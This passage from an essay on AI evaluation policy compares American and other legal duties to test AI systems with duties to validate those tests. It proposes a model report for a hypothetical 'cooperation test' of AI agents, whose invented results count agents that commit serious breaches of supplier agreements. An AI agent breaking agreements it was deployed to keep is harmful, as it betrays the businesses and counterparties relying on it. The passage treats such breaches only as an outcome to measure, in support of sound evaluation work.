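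American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to summarize their assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. The act also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about these risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law requires evidence that a developer's tests predict behavior in use, so a developer could honestly report a good result on a test with no validity.

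New York City's rules on automated hiring tools show the difference between the two duties. Employers must have an independent auditor compare the tool's selection rates across groups every year, using the same calculation as the four-fifths rule, and must publish the results. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer with a low ratio must justify the tool with validity evidence, but the city's audit requirement ends once the employer publishes the ratio.

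In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US standards agency NIST asks organizations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of actual use and to document how far the results generalize. It also asks them to evaluate whether their testing methods are effective, which in effect means validating their tests. A newer draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out four stages for designing evaluations around an organization's own goals. NIST took comments on it until October 2026.

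The following table separates the two duties.

| Source | Duty to test? | Duty to validate the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | No | Yes, if the procedure has an adverse impact |
| *State v. Loomis* | No | No, but judges must know if local validation is missing |
| *Ewert v. Canada* | No | Yes, by researching accuracy for Indigenous prisoners |
| First Step Act | Yes | Yes, every year |
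| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Not explicitly |
| EU code, most capable models | Yes, for signatories | Partly, through external validity |
| California's 2025 act | Developers must describe and summarize their assessments | No |
| New York City's hiring rules | Yes, for differences in selection rates | No |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Lawmakers have some reason to require testing before validation. A validation study of rare misconduct needs many models and reliable records of what they did, and few developers have both. But lawmakers could already require developers to keep those records, define the criterion in advance, and publish a comparison of test results with outcomes once enough outcomes exist. The First Step Act shows that a legislature can impose such a duty without first deciding how accurate a tool must be.

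### A reporting table for an AI disposition test

The professional standards already cover most of what a report on an AI disposition test would need. The main addition is a precise description of the system, because the same model can behave differently with different instructions or tools. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of two medical assistants built on one model, which no test of the model alone could distinguish. The first answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the second has to ask about the patient's medications and allergies first.

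They propose labelling each claim with the level at which researchers gathered the evidence: the model's training, its responses to fixed inputs, its interactions with users, or its conduct in a real workplace. In their main audit of ten well-known benchmarks, most of the evidence was about responses to fixed inputs. A developer with only that kind of evidence should not present it as showing how the model behaves in use.

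The table is a model report for the company's cooperation test. All the results are invented.

| Item | What the company reports | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing agents for supplier contracts under $50,000; not deciding which agents can work unsupervised | *Standards*: evidence for each use |
| System version and sample | 400 single agents built on 20 named models, with their instructions, tools and memory settings; conduct measured in real use | *Standards* and *Albemarle*: a described and relevant sample; EU AI Act: the system's version; Vishwarupe and colleagues: the level of evidence |
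| Criterion and its source | Share of agreements kept, and whether the agent committed a serious breach; from logs, complaints and random investigations, by staff who did not know the scores | SIOP *Principles* and *Albemarle*: a relevant, clearly defined criterion; PROBAST+AI: outcomes judged without knowledge of the predictions |
| Interval | Tested in March; conduct measured from April to June | TRIPOD+AI: the prediction period; RAGEE: length of follow-up |
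| Base rate | 40 of 400 agents (10%) committed a serious breach | RAGEE: how often the outcome occurred |
| Discrimination | AUC of .65 for serious breaches (95% confidence interval .55 to .75) | TRIPOD+AI: performance with confidence intervals |
| Calibration | 56 serious breaches predicted and 40 observed, an E/O of 1.40 (1.04 to 1.88), with a calibration curve | TRIPOD+AI: calibration as well as discrimination |
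| Baselines | Capability scores alone correlate at .15 with agreements kept; adding the cooperation test gives .24 on new agents | *Standards*: analysis alongside other predictors in use; the previous model's record is a further baseline for AI |
| Corrections | Observed validity .20; .26 after correction for a criterion reliability of .60; no correction for range restriction, because all 400 agents were deployed | *Standards*, SIOP *Principles* and Uniform Guidelines: corrected and uncorrected coefficients |
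| Who ran the study | The company designed the test; an outside team registered the analysis and counted the breaches; all results are public, including those of failed versions | TRIPOD+AI: funding, conflicts and registration; RAGEE: the authors' interests |

The company should also explain how it calculated its confidence intervals. The usual formula, which assumes that the 400 agents are independent, gives an interval of .10 to .29 for the observed validity of .20. But each model has 20 agents, and agents built on the same model probably behave alike. If the 400 agents provided only as much information as 80 independent ones, the interval would be −.02 to .40, and the company could no longer be confident that its test predicts anything.
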